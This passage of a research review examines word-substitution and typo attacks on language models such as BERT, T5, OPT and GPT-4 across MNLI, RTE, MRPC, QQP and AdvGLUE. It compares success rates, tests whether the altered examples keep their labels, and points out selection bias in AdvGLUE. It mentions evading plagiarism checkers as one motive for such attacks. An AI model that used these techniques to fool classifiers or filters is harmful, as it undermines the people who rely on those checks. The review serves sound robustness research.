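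of cases. Setting this to 0.40 gives a true share of about 29%. With a 10% error rate, the same reasoning gives about 35%. So TextFooler, PWWS and TextBugger probably changed about a third of the labels rather than 40%.

Disagreement over the original labels adds to the problem. MNLI's own annotators didn't always choose the official label, so even a competent judge would disagree with some official labels on unaltered pairs. This seems to have happened with one DeepWordBug example, in which the attack misspelled "bait" as "bjit" in the hypothesis "Tommy took the bait of the treaty". GPT-4 chose contradiction where the official label is neutral, but the typo can hardly have changed the relation between the sentences. Gupta and colleagues don't report how GPT-4 labels the unaltered pairs, which would have shown how often this happens.

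GPT-4 also erred in the other direction. In one example, the premise describes a good restaurant in the village, and BAE changed the hypothesis "The village has nowhere to dine" to "another village has nowhere to dine". T5-Small changed its prediction from contradiction to neutral, which is surely right because the premise contains nothing about other villages. GPT-4 kept the old label, so T5-Small's answer counted as an error.

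The 35% of TextFooler pairs that the human couldn't label are a bigger concern than GPT-4's mistakes. GPT-4 labelled these pairs anyway, and if it picked the original label, the attack could still count as a success. A better judge wouldn't fix this, because many of the pairs have no clear answer. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) were even harsher about attacks on BERT. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, they concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning.

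### Paraphrase tests and other fixed tests

For paraphrase, Gupta and colleagues ran all 19 models through 53 behavioural tests for QQP, the Quora question pairs, instead of attacking them. Each test checks one simple skill. For example, a model should treat "How can I become more religious?" and "How can I become more spiritual?" as duplicates, but not a question asking whether Elizabeth is beating Adam and one asking whether Adam is beating Elizabeth. All the models scored at least 89% on ordinary QQP data, but overall accuracy on the tests went as low as 51%. The table gives the number of tests for the best model in each family.

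| Model | At least 95% accuracy | Below 60% accuracy | Lost 10 points or more at some step up in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 24 | 15 | 1 |
| DeBERTa-Large | 24 | 12 | 1 |
| OPT-6.7B | 18 | 17 | 20 |
| GPT-2-XL | 14 | 19 | 10 |
| T5-11B | 24 | 8 | 12 |

T5-11B had the fewest bad failures, though it did well on no more tests than RoBERTa-Large, which is about 30 times smaller. T5 had 12 large drops in score from one size to the next and RoBERTa had one, but T5 comes in five sizes and RoBERTa in two, so T5 had four chances to get worse on each test and RoBERTa had only one. Some failures may also come from flaws in the tests. No model scored above 60% on one test whose printed example labels "less hopeful" and "more hopeless" as different questions, even though the test's description says they are equivalent.

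PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning, was much harder. T5-11B had the smallest fall of any model trained on QQP, from 92.1% on QQP to 50.8% on its PAWS version. The only result for models trained on MRPC is similar. OPT-350M had the smallest fall there, 19 points, from 68.2% on MRPC to 48.8% on PAWS pairs from Wikipedia, so every T5 model lost at least that much. But OPT-350M had little accuracy to lose because it had apparently learned almost nothing, as always answering "equivalent" would score about 68.2% on MRPC.

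Inference tests with fixed examples show how much an attack gains by searching for harmful changes. On MNLI pairs with spelling mistakes not chosen to fool a model, the best models scored about 90%, within two points of T5-11B's 91.5% on ordinary pairs. DeepWordBug also changes only spelling, but it picks the words and misspellings that do the most damage.

Training data made a large difference on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but may not follow from it. On the pairs where the hypothesis is a continuous stretch of the premise, no model trained on the usual inference data scored above 70.3%. T5-11B scored 97.8% after training on WANLI, a data set that crowdworkers and a language model wrote together. The architecture and pretraining were unchanged, so reliance on word overlap partly reflects the fine-tuning data. Nobody attacked the WANLI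 model, so it isn't known whether it also resists word replacement.

### Which BERT and T5 comparisons are missing

None of the attack studies discussed so far runs the same search on both BERT and T5 for MNLI, RTE or MRPC. The table shows which live word-level attacks these studies cover, counting TextBugger as a word-level attack.

| Benchmark | Attacks on BERT | Attacks on T5 | Same attack on both |
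|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | TextFooler, BERT-Attack, RL-ATTACK, learner errors | TextFooler, BAE, PWWS, TextBugger | TextFooler, in separate studies |
| RTE | none | none | none |
| MRPC | TextFooler, TextBugger, learner errors, shared-word swaps | adapted geometry attack | none |

*Finite-context Indexing of Restricted Output Space for NLP Models Facing Noisy Input* (2023) nearly fills the RTE gap for BERT. It tests BERT-Base on six GLUE tasks, including all three benchmarks, and searches for damaging noise in the input. But it studies noisy text rather than synonyms, evaluates defences by their average accuracy over the six tasks, and has no T5 results.

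The closest to a direct comparison of BERT and T5 is TextFooler on matched MNLI. Jin and colleagues overturned 89% of BERT-Base's correct answers by changing the hypothesis, and Gupta and colleagues also changed the hypothesis to attack T5. But the two studies used different code, thresholds and test pairs, and any of these differences could shift the success rate by more than the gap between the models.

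Adding BERT to Gupta and colleagues' released code would fill the MNLI cell with little effort, but the comparison would need more than 100 pairs. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 85% and 90% requires about 700 correctly answered pairs per model. MNLI and MRPC both have enough. RTE's development set would supply only about 200, so the test could easily miss a gap of less than ten points. Researchers could hold back some of RTE's 2,500 training pairs and attack those as well, but they would have to use T5.1.1 because the original T5 was pretrained on those pairs with their labels.

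## Whether the altered sentences keep their correct labels

Attack success rates include cases in which the new words changed the correct label. Judging by GPT-4's labels, this is perhaps a third of cases for some attacks on MNLI. Some studies with human judges found little harm, while others found almost every attack invalid. The results differ largely because judges were asked about the label in some studies and about the meaning in others.

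### Why sentence pairs are more fragile

A slightly wrong synonym seldom changes whether a movie review is positive or negative, but it can easily change an inference label. The effect depends on which sentence contains the new word, as the "kid" and "girl" example showed. Broader words have the opposite effect from narrower ones. Suppose the premise is "A bird landed on the fence" and the hypothesis is "A bird landed".

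| Replacement for "bird" | In the hypothesis only | In the premise only |
|---|---|---|
| "animal" (broader) | still an entailment | no longer an entailment |
| "sparrow" (narrower) | no longer an entailment | still an entailment |

Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so "no animal landed" implies "no bird landed" but not the other way round. In a paraphrase task, replacing a word in either sentence with a more general or more specific one can make the original label wrong. MRPC's judges accepted some differences in detail, but no clear rule sets the limit.

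Pairs labelled neutral or "not equivalent" are more likely to keep their correct labels, because two sentences that differ in meaning usually still differ after a few word swaps. The swaps should therefore change the correct label most often in entailments and paraphrases, which are probably also the easiest pairs to attack.

The search adds to the problem because it keeps the words that most lower the original label's score. For an accurate model, those will often be words that change the relation between the sentences. In the bridge example, "viaduct" lowered the entailment score more than "span" did, as it should have. A model that did not distinguish a bridge from a viaduct would have looked more robust.

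### A worked example from MRPC

In the culvert example from Yang and colleagues, both original sentences report that crews were installing a new culvert, a channel that carries water under a road, so that motorists could use the eastbound lanes. The first adds that storm clouds threatened more rain. The attack, on OPT-2.7B, replaced 13 words in the first sentence and three in the second. These are the changes to words that the two sentences had shared:

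| Original word | In the first sentence | In the second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| worked | acted | worked |
| install | mount | install |
| new | nouvelle | newer |
| culvert | drains | septic |
| highway | avenue | highway |
| motorists | chauffeurs | motorists |
| lanes | routing | lanes |
| travel | voyage | tours |

Yang and colleagues don't print the correct label. If it was "equivalent", a literal reader would probably now disagree. Drains carry water away, while "septic" suggests a sewage tank, so the crews seem to be doing different jobs. A more forgiving reader would attribute the odd words to bad translation and call the sentences equivalent, because both still have crews working on a road to open the eastbound lanes. Someone else might reasonably refuse to choose, so a model that answers "not equivalent" has not clearly made a mistake.

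The replacements only made the sentences less alike, so an original label of "not equivalent" is still correct, and a model that switched to "equivalent" would be wrong.

The main damage comes from replacing the same word differently in the two sentences. "Drains" is a tolerable substitute for "culvert", and "septic" is at least related to drainage, but the two substitutes are not interchangeable. A check that compares each new word with the original could accept both. Replacing "culvert" with "drain" in both sentences would have kept the relation between them intact.

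### What human judges found

Three studies asked people to label altered texts. Jin and colleagues gave two native English speakers a shuffled mix of original and altered texts, including 100 altered texts from each of two data sets. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, had three people judge each altered example from their attack, which used the same WordNet synonyms as PWWS. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about nine attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, but all the texts were reviews.

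The table gives the share of altered texts that people labeled correctly. For Jin and colleagues, it gives the share that people labeled the same way they had labeled the original.

| Study | Attack | Text | Share, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | TextFooler | movie reviews | 92 |
| Jin and colleagues | TextFooler | SNLI sentence pairs | 85 |
| Maheshwary and colleagues | their own | movie reviews | 94 |
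| Maheshwary and colleagues | their own | MNLI sentence pairs | 91 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | TextFooler | reviews | 85.9 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | PWWS | reviews | 74.8 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | BERT-Attack | reviews | 71.1 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | BAE | reviews | 55.4 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | none | reviews | 88.8 |

As expected, both studies that included sentence pairs found lower agreement on them than on reviews, but with 100 examples of each kind, a seven-point gap could be due to chance. The 91% agreement on MNLI is oddly high, since MNLI's own annotators matched the official label slightly less often on unaltered pairs. One likely reason is that attacks start only from pairs that BERT classifies correctly, which tend to be clearer.

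TextFooler's changes to reviews did not significantly affect how people labelled them, but BAE's changes reduced people's accuracy to close to chance. BAE's strict sentence-similarity check evidently does little to prevent changes that make the original label unclear.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, showed crowdworkers the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning. Ten people rated each example from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, below the 4 that Morris and colleagues required. They warn that asking how similar two texts are, as Jin and colleagues did, produces higher ratings because the texts share most of their words.

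Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to tighten TextFooler's rules. They raised the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 95.1% to 14.8% on MNLI and from 94.5% to 7.2% on SNLI. At the MNLI rates, a model with 85% clean accuracy would score about 72% under the stricter attack, compared with 4% under the original.

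The word-similarity rule limited the attack the most. Without it, the attack succeeded on 82.7% of MNLI pairs, compared with 44.4% without the sentence check and 15.4% without the grammar checker. On movie reviews, replacing TextFooler's greedy search with a more thorough genetic search under the same strict rules raised the success rate only from 10.6% to 12.0%.

The people in this study rated only reviews. Morris and colleagues applied the resulting limits to MNLI and SNLI without asking anyone to judge the altered pairs, so some of the remaining 14.8% may still have changed labels. One of their examples changes "film" to "films", which is harmless in a review, but a hypothesis with the plural might no longer follow from a premise about one film. But strict limits also block good replacements, so the 80-point drop doesn't mean that 80% of MNLI pairs had invalid attacks.

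Hauser and colleagues reached their figure of 96% to 99% invalid attacks less directly. They attacked BERT on news stories and Yelp reviews with TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE. Crowdworkers then saw 100 individual word replacements from each attack, with a few words of context, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the meaning survived. The share rated above 5 ("somewhat agree") was 24% for TextFooler, 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

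Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every replacement is valid. If *q* is the share of valid replacements and *p*(*i*) the share of attacks that replace *i* words, the share of valid attacks is roughly

Σ *p*(*i*) · *q*ⁱ, summed over every *i*.

With *q* = 0.24, an attack that replaces one word has a 24% chance of being valid, and one that replaces three has a 1.4% chance. Averaged over all the attacks, the estimated chance was about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE. The formula assumes that each replacement is independent of the others. Hauser and colleagues argue that this probably overestimates how many attacks are valid, because people become less forgiving as the number of changes grows.

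This tests whether the meaning survives, not whether the label is still correct. TextFooler's 4% and the 85.9% from Dyrmishi and colleagues are compatible, because a review can lose much of its exact meaning and still be obviously negative. In a sentence pair, a change of meaning is more likely to change the label too, so the share of invalid attacks should lie between these two figures, as the estimate of a third from GPT-4's labels does. None of these studies had people judge examples from MRPC or RTE.

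### Whether the substitutes are synonyms

Many replacement words don't mean the same thing as the original word in its sentence. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in news stories while attacking BERT. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms of the word in the sense used, and 75.4% were synonyms of another sense. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" fits but "urge" doesn't, although WordNet lists both as synonyms of "recommend".

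Chiang and Lee also looked at each word's 30 nearest neighbours in an embedding table like TextFooler's. On average, only 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 were synonyms in a different sense. About 27 had no listed relation to the original word. These counts rely on WordNet, which can miss acceptable substitutes, and nobody rated the 27 by hand. The counts also describe the candidates before filtering.

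The filters don't reliably remove bad candidates. Word similarity was only slightly better than chance at separating synonyms that fit a word's meaning in the sentence from synonyms for its other meanings. Replacing words with antonyms lowered the sentence encoder's similarity score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. This matters more for inference than for news topic classification, because an antonym can turn an entailment into a contradiction while leaving a story's topic unchanged.

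Because the stricter TextFooler sets high similarity limits, it tends to replace a word with another form of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend". A grammar checker is supposed to reject the ungrammatical replacements, but when Chiang and Lee deliberately introduced an average of 4.37 verb errors into each of 1,039 texts, the checker flagged fewer than one error per text.

### Unnatural text that people still understand

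In *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model* (2022), Wang, Bao and colleagues argued that unnatural examples are a poor test because such text seldom occurs in practice. They trained an anomaly detector to recognize altered text, using three review datasets and MNLI. On MNLI, it detected 87.6% of TextFooler's examples and 86.4% of BERT-Attack's, but also flagged 11% to 13% of unaltered pairs.

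They then let the attacks use only sentences that the detector accepted. On MNLI, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 86.5% to 38.3%, and BERT-Attack's from 89.8% to 15.2%. This is a fairer test than rejecting examples afterwards, because the attack can try another replacement when the detector rejects a sentence. But like Gupta and colleagues' detector, this one doesn't check whether the label is still correct.

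If people read a garbled sentence correctly and a model doesn't, the model has made an error, even though the text is unnatural. Hauser and colleagues defended BERT by adding randomly altered copies of the training texts to its fine-tuning data, which cut TextFooler's success rate on Yelp from 90.5% to 29.8% with almost no loss of clean accuracy. They saw this as evidence that the attacks mostly feed BERT unfamiliar data, but it also means that ordinary fine-tuning had left a weakness that could have been reduced.

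Attackers also don't always have to write naturally. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that obviously altered text is no real threat, because fake news must convince people as well as get past a filter. That is true of fake news, but people sharing illegal PDFs, an example from Morris and colleagues, don't care whether a file looks altered as long as they can read it. A student trying to get a copied paper past a plagiarism checker does need grammatical sentences, and that case is closer to paraphrase detection. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) add in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* that real users make visible mistakes, so a good test should include some.

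These are good reasons to count text that is strange but clear, but they don't justify counting the culvert pair, because its correct answer is hard to decide.

### How invalid examples distort a ranking

Invalid examples lower every model's score, but not equally, because an attack produces more of them when it has to change more words. This can distort comparisons between models. Chen, Gao and colleagues had three people judge 50 successful examples at each of several perturbation rates, all from single texts. The share of valid examples fell from 44% with 5% of the words replaced by synonyms to 32% at 10% and 20% at 30%.

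In a hypothetical example, models A and B each classify 900 of 1,000 pairs correctly. The attack replaces one word to make A misclassify a pair and three to make B do so, and each replacement has an 80% chance of leaving the correct label unchanged.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Words replaced per success | 1 | 3 |
| Successful attacks | 800 | 850 |
| Accuracy under attack | 10% | 5% |
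| Chance that the label survives | 80% | 51% |
| Valid successes | 640 | 435 |
| Accuracy counting only valid successes | 26% | 46.5% |

A looks more robust by the usual measure, but B is far more robust when invalid examples are not counted. The last row overstates the robustness of both models, because an attack that had to avoid invalid replacements might have found valid ones. Even so, B scores lower on the usual measure because it is harder to fool.

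On MNLI, Li and colleagues had to replace about three times as large a share of words to fool ESIM as to fool BERT-Large, so ESIM's lower accuracy under attack probably reflects more examples whose original labels are no longer correct.

The same problem affects the MRPC comparison between T5 and OPT. Yang and colleagues' attack replaced about 6.4 words per pair for T5-770M and 2.2 for OPT-1.3B, and its success rate was 62 points higher against T5. If each replacement had a 90% chance of preserving the label, the gap would shrink to about 27 points when counting only successes that kept the correct label. At 80%, it would be about nine. The 90% and 80% figures are guesses, and the word counts may include failed attacks, but changed labels could account for much of T5's apparent weakness. Estimating the effect on the ranking of BERT and T5 would require word counts for both models under the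 same attack.

Wang, Bao and colleagues provide direct evidence that unnatural examples can affect a ranking. They ran the same attacks on three encoder-only models with and without the anomaly detector, using movie-review sentences.

| Model | TextFooler success, no detector, % | TextFooler success, with detector, % | BERT-Attack success, no detector, % | BERT-Attack success, with detector, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
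| BERT | 80.5 | 35.2 | 84.7 | 13.9 |
| RoBERTa | 67.6 | 36.3 | 73.7 | 17.4 |
| ELECTRA | 63.6 | 33.6 | 70.8 | 14.2 |

BERT looks clearly the weakest without the detector, but with it, BERT and ELECTRA are within two points of each other under both attacks, and RoBERTa is slightly more vulnerable than either. TextFooler still succeeds about a third of the time with the detector, so the gap didn't close just because the attack stopped working. BERT's disadvantage came mostly from text that the detector would have rejected. Nobody has repeated this comparison with T5 or on sentence pairs.

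Setting the same limit on changed words for every model would reduce the distortion, and Chen, Gao and colleagues recommend reporting a separate score at each perturbation rate. But an attack that changes fewer words than another does not necessarily keep more labels correct. On MNLI hypotheses, BERT-Attack replaced far fewer words than TextFooler, yet their sentence-similarity scores were close, at 0.55 and 0.57. On reviews, people labelled BERT-Attack's examples correctly less often than TextFooler's. A more direct solution is to have people check the labels before testing any model, as in Adversarial GLUE.

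## Scores on a fixed, human-checked test set

Adversarial GLUE (AdvGLUE) is a fixed set of altered GLUE examples whose labels people have checked. Unlike the live attacks, it provides scores for both BERT and T5 on MNLI and RTE from a single study. T5-Large scores well above BERT-Large on both tasks. But every word-level example was included because it fooled BERT and RoBERTa, and that selection alone could account for much of the gap.

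### Building the test set

Wang, Xu and colleagues built AdvGLUE from the labelled development sets of five GLUE tasks: MNLI, RTE, QQP, SST-2 (movie reviews), and QNLI (judging whether a sentence answers a question). MRPC is not included, so QQP is the only paraphrase task. It is an imperfect substitute because most MRPC pairs are equivalent, whereas 297 of the 422 QQP pairs in AdvGLUE's test set are not.

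Adversarial GLUE ran five word-level attacks against three surrogate models trained on GLUE: a BERT, a RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTas. The attacks were TextFooler, BERT-Attack, TextBugger, SememePSO and CompAttack. SememePSO takes replacement words from HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into smaller units, and searches for the most damaging combination. CompAttack is a white-box attack that mixes typos, dictionary synonyms and words suggested by context.

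An altered example then had to meet four conditions:

1. It fools all three surrogates, including the two it was not made for.
2. It changes at most 15% of the words.
3. At least four of five crowdworkers agree on its label.
4. The label they agree on is the original one.

To qualify, the workers had to label at least 85% of 20 unaltered examples correctly. Few of TextFooler's examples met every condition. The table gives the share that each condition removed.

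| TextFooler examples removed, % | MNLI | RTE | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not fool every surrogate | 43.2 | 67.4 | 58.6 |
| Changed too many words | 45.9 | 7.8 | 29.4 |
| Too little agreement among workers | 6.4 | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| Workers agreed on a different label | 2.1 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| Total | 97.6 | 89.2 | 96.5 |

Wang, Xu and colleagues rejected around 90% of their adversarial examples, and their breakdown shows that most of these were removed before any person saw them. The breakdown therefore doesn't support their abstract, which attributes the rejections to changed meanings and misled annotators. The limit on the proportion of changed words removed far more examples from MNLI than from RTE, probably because RTE's texts are longer and one changed word is a smaller proportion of them.

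The workers still rejected 78% of the TextFooler examples that reached them on MNLI, 57% on RTE and 71% on QQP. These rates are well above the share of changed labels estimated from GPT-4's answers, about a third, for at least two reasons. First, requiring four out of five workers to agree is strict, since even on unaltered MNLI pairs a qualified worker matched the official label only 80.4% of the time. Second, examples that fool three models are more likely than most to have a changed label, so the first filter leaves a higher share of changed labels than the attack produced.

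The remaining examples are more trustworthy than raw attack output, though some are still odd. In one QQP question, "influenced" became "infected", so the question is now which people you've never met "have infected your life the most". The workers evidently judged that it still matched a question about who had the greatest influence on your life.

Wang, Xu and colleagues also report a human accuracy of about 90% on the finished set, but their method nearly guarantees a high figure. They kept only the examples on which at least four of five workers agreed, then compared one randomly chosen worker with the majority, so the expected accuracy can't be below 80%.

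### How much of the set is word replacement

The finished set also contains sentence-level changes and examples written by people. Some of the sentence-level changes rewrite the syntax, and others add distracting text, such as a web address or the words "and true is true". The human-written examples include items from ANLI, a set of inference pairs that people wrote to fool BERT and RoBERTa.

| Kind of item in the test set | MNLI | RTE | QQP |
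|---|---|---|---|
| Word replacement (TextFooler, BERT-Attack, SememePSO) | 344 | 101 | 94 |
| Typos (TextBugger) | 402 | 44 | 151 |
| Mixed word-level (CompAttack) | 128 | 23 | 75 |
| Sentence-level | 603 | 136 | 37 |
| Human-written | 387 | 0 | 65 |
| Total | 1,864 | 304 | 422 |

Word substitutions make up only 18% of AdvGLUE's MNLI items, 33% of its RTE items and 22% of its QQP items, so a score on any of these tasks mostly measures performance on other kinds of adversarial examples. Typos are common because more of them passed the filters, which removed 87% of the MNLI examples generated by TextBugger, a typo-based attack, and 98% of those generated by TextFooler, which substitutes words.

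### Scores by task

Wang, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the ordinary GLUE training data. The last row shows the score of a classifier that always predicts the most common label in the test set.

| Model | MNLI (matched / mismatched), % | RTE, % | QQP, accuracy / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 28.7 / 27.1 | 40.5 | 37.9 / 16.6 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 50.8 / 39.6 | 45.4 | 57.1 / 41.8 |
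| ELECTRA-Large | 14.6 / 20.2 | 23.0 | 61.4 / 42.4 |
| T5-Large | 48.4 / 39.0 | 62.8 | 63.0 / 55.7 |
| ALBERT-XXLarge | 51.8 / 44.2 | 73.0 | 56.4 / 32.4 |
| DeBERTa-Large | 58.4 / 52.5 | 78.9 | 60.4 / 48.0 |
| Always the commonest label | about 38 | 59.5 | 70.4 / 0 |

On AdvGLUE, T5 beats BERT by 20 points on matched MNLI, 12 on mismatched MNLI, 22 on RTE and 25 on QQP. T5 already led on the ordinary development sets, scoring 84.1% on RTE to BERT's 69.0%, a gap of 15 points. On MNLI that earlier gap was only about three points, so most of T5's MNLI lead appears only on the altered text.

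T5 leads the other models, but its 62.8% on RTE is barely above the 59.5% it would get by always answering "not entailment". On QQP, every model scored lower than it would have by always giving the most common answer.

T5's lead on QQP comes mostly from the equivalent pairs. Only one set of counts fits both the accuracy and F1 scores. In it, BERT recognized 26 of the 125 equivalent pairs and T5 recognized 98, while on the 297 pairs that are not equivalent, BERT got 134 right and T5 got 168. T5 is therefore 58 percentage points ahead on equivalent pairs and 11 ahead on the rest, as one would expect if BERT relies on word overlap more than T5 does.

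### Word-level changes alone

Wang, Xu and colleagues also give scores for each word-level attack, averaged over the five tasks.

| Model | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | SememePSO | TextBugger (typos) | CompAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 42.0 | 45.2 | 45.9 | 32.0 | 33.9 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 56.5 | 60.5 | 49.8 | 57.2 | 55.9 |
| ELECTRA-Large | 43.1 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 45.1 | 47.3 |
| T5-Large | 60.0 | 64.6 | 59.8 | 67.9 | 58.5 |
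| ALBERT-XXLarge | 66.7 | 73.5 | 70.4 | 67.6 | 59.5 |
| DeBERTa-Large | 65.1 | 68.0 | 65.3 | 74.9 | 62.5 |

T5 leads BERT by 36 points on typos but by only 14 to 19 on the three attacks that replace whole words. The overall AdvGLUE averages, 56.8 for T5 and 33.7 for BERT, therefore exaggerate how much better T5 handles synonyms. This is partly because they include template-based questions about time and negation, such as whether "Is Alfred Kennedy an analyst?" means the same as "Is Alfred Kennedy becoming an analyst?" T5 got 69.0% of these right and BERT 16.3%, though no attack had altered them. Both models scored 23.2% on MNLI items that need arithmetic.

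The averages are rough because some of the groups are tiny. BERT-Attack has only 17 QQP items, which count as much toward its average as its 114 MNLI items. Sampling error on each average is about two to four points. T5's leads over BERT are probably too large to come from sampling error, but its leads of about four points over RoBERTa on TextFooler and BERT-Attack could.

The averages also include movie reviews and QNLI, and the paper doesn't give separate word-level scores for MNLI or RTE. Anyone can now calculate these by rerunning the models on the full test set, which AdvGLUE's website released in January 2024 with the attack method marked on each item.

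### The sampling error on RTE

With only 304 items, the RTE gap could in principle be luck. BERT got 123 right and T5 got 191. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their accuracies and *n* is the number of items, the standard error of the difference is

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*] = √[(0.241 + 0.234)/304] ≈ 0.040.

The gap is 0.224, or about 5.7 standard errors, so chance in the choice of items is not a plausible explanation.

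The formula treats the two models' answers as independent, although both models answered the same items. The true standard error depends on how often they failed on the same items, but even the overlap that gives the largest error leaves a gap of about four standard errors. Several attacks may also have altered the same original pair, which would make the 304 items less informative than 304 separate ones. If they were as informative as only 150 separate ones, the gap would again be about four standard errors.

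Differences between training runs are a bigger worry. The study includes an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa and three versions fine-tuned with methods meant to improve robustness. The four models scored 39.5%, 45.4%, 62.2% and 70.4% on RTE. All four started from a pretrained RoBERTa, yet their scores differ by up to 31 points, more than the scores of BERT and T5 do. With only one run of each model, it's unclear how much of the gap between BERT and T5 would persist if they were fine-tuned again.

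BERT got 123 answers right, which is also the number of entailments in the test set, so a model that always answered "entailment" would have scored the same. This is probably a coincidence, since BERT scored much higher on ordinary RTE data.

### Why the selection favours T5

The main flaw in the comparison, which none of these calculations addresses, is that Wang, Xu and colleagues selected the word-level examples because BERT and RoBERTa got them wrong, and then tested BERT and RoBERTa on them. The tested models had different random seeds from the surrogates used for selection, but were otherwise near-copies. The surrogates would score zero on these items by construction, and near-copies make many of the same mistakes. This is how BERT can score below random guessing, which would earn 33% on MNLI and 50% on RTE.

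Suppose models A and B each misclassify 400 of 1,000 altered pairs, including 250 that both misclassify. On a test set made of A's 400 errors, A scores 0% and B scores 37.5%. Suppose a copy of A, fine-tuned with a different seed, also misclassifies 400 of the 1,000 pairs, 350 of them the same as A's. The copy scores 12.5% on the test set, 25 points below B, even though all three models are equally robust on the full 1,000 pairs. If the test set were made of B's errors instead, A would score 37.5% and B would score 0%.

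RoBERTa scored 86.6% on ordinary RTE data, slightly better than T5, but fell to 45.4% on AdvGLUE, 17 points behind T5. On MNLI it kept pace with T5 despite the handicap, so it might well score higher than T5 there in a test without the handicap.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect more systematically. They compared 18 models, none of them T5, on test sets filtered to remove the examples that were easy for one model, and repeated this with each model as the filter. Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when the filter used its own pretrained version, and none rose. On MNLI, filtering with the strongest model reduced every score to 45% or less and scrambled the ranking. The pattern was similar on ANLI, where RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on the two rounds that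 people had written to fool it, while most other models scored at about chance.

Wang, Xu and colleagues knew of this concern and argued that requiring examples to fool all three surrogates isolates weaknesses that many kinds of model share. They also pointed out that ELECTRA scored lower on average than RoBERTa even though it was not a surrogate. The argument about shared weaknesses is partly right, since T5 is more likely to make mistakes that BERT and RoBERTa have in common. But the selection used no T5 model, and two of the three surrogates were RoBERTa models.

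ELECTRA's failure on two tasks doesn't show that the selection treated BERT and T5 alike. ELECTRA scored about the same as T5 on SST-2, QNLI and QQP, and did far worse than guessing only on MNLI and RTE. Its labels may have been mixed up, since swapping its two RTE answers would turn 23% into 77%, close to DeBERTa's score. Its 90% on ordinary RTE data is evidence against this, unless that figure came from a different run.

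T5 is better compared with ALBERT and DeBERTa, which weren't surrogates either. Both beat T5 on MNLI and RTE, even though they are more similar to BERT, which should if anything have lowered their scores. T5's lead over BERT is therefore not evidence that T5 is unusually robust.

### A fairer design

A fair comparison of BERT and T5 would use examples made by attacking both models. Researchers could run the same attacks on a fine-tuned BERT and a fine-tuned T5, have people check the labels, keep equal numbers of examples from each, and record which model each example came from. They would then compare BERT's accuracy on the examples made against T5 with T5's accuracy on those made against BERT, so that neither model is scored on sentences selected for its own mistakes.

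This still assumes that the attack works equally well on both models. If it is worse at finding adversarial examples for T5, the T5 examples will be milder and BERT will look better. A third set, made against an unrelated model, would provide a check because its examples would not be tailored to BERT or T5. Each family would also need several fine-tuning runs, and examples from different sources should have similar numbers of changed words.

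Phang and colleagues similarly suggest combining a diverse group of models to select examples. They warn that this takes far more resources and would not stop the filter from favouring examples on which human annotators disagree. Checking labels as strictly as AdvGLUE does would address the disagreement, but would leave mostly clear-cut pairs.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same items

In *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE's test set, with a short instruction and no fine-tuning. They also tested both models on the corresponding unaltered GLUE examples, so the drop in performance can be measured directly.

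| Model and items | MNLI (matched / mismatched), % | RTE, % | QQP, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, unaltered | 68.1 / 72.9 | 85.9 | 85.4 |
| GPT-3.5, AdvGLUE | 57.7 / 53.0 | 81.9 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4, unaltered | 83.0 / 81.2 | 94.4 | 91.9 |
| GPT-4, AdvGLUE | 70.0 / 68.0 | 88.8 | 92.2 |

GPT-4 lost 13 points on MNLI, six on RTE and none on QQP. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both scored higher on AdvGLUE than T5-Large, even though T5-Large had been trained on the tasks and was much more accurate than GPT-3.5 on standard MNLI. Averaged over tasks, the word-level attacks caused GPT-4 to misclassify 19.8% of items and GPT-3.5 27.5%. Typos were the least effective of these attacks against both models.

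The wording of the instruction sometimes affected accuracy more than the altered words did. With three different instructions, GPT-3.5's QQP accuracy on AdvGLUE was 82.0%, 56.2% and 73.0%, and its accuracy on unaltered pairs varied almost as much. Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the instruction makes no significant difference to robustness, which is reasonable for the average over tasks but not for QQP.

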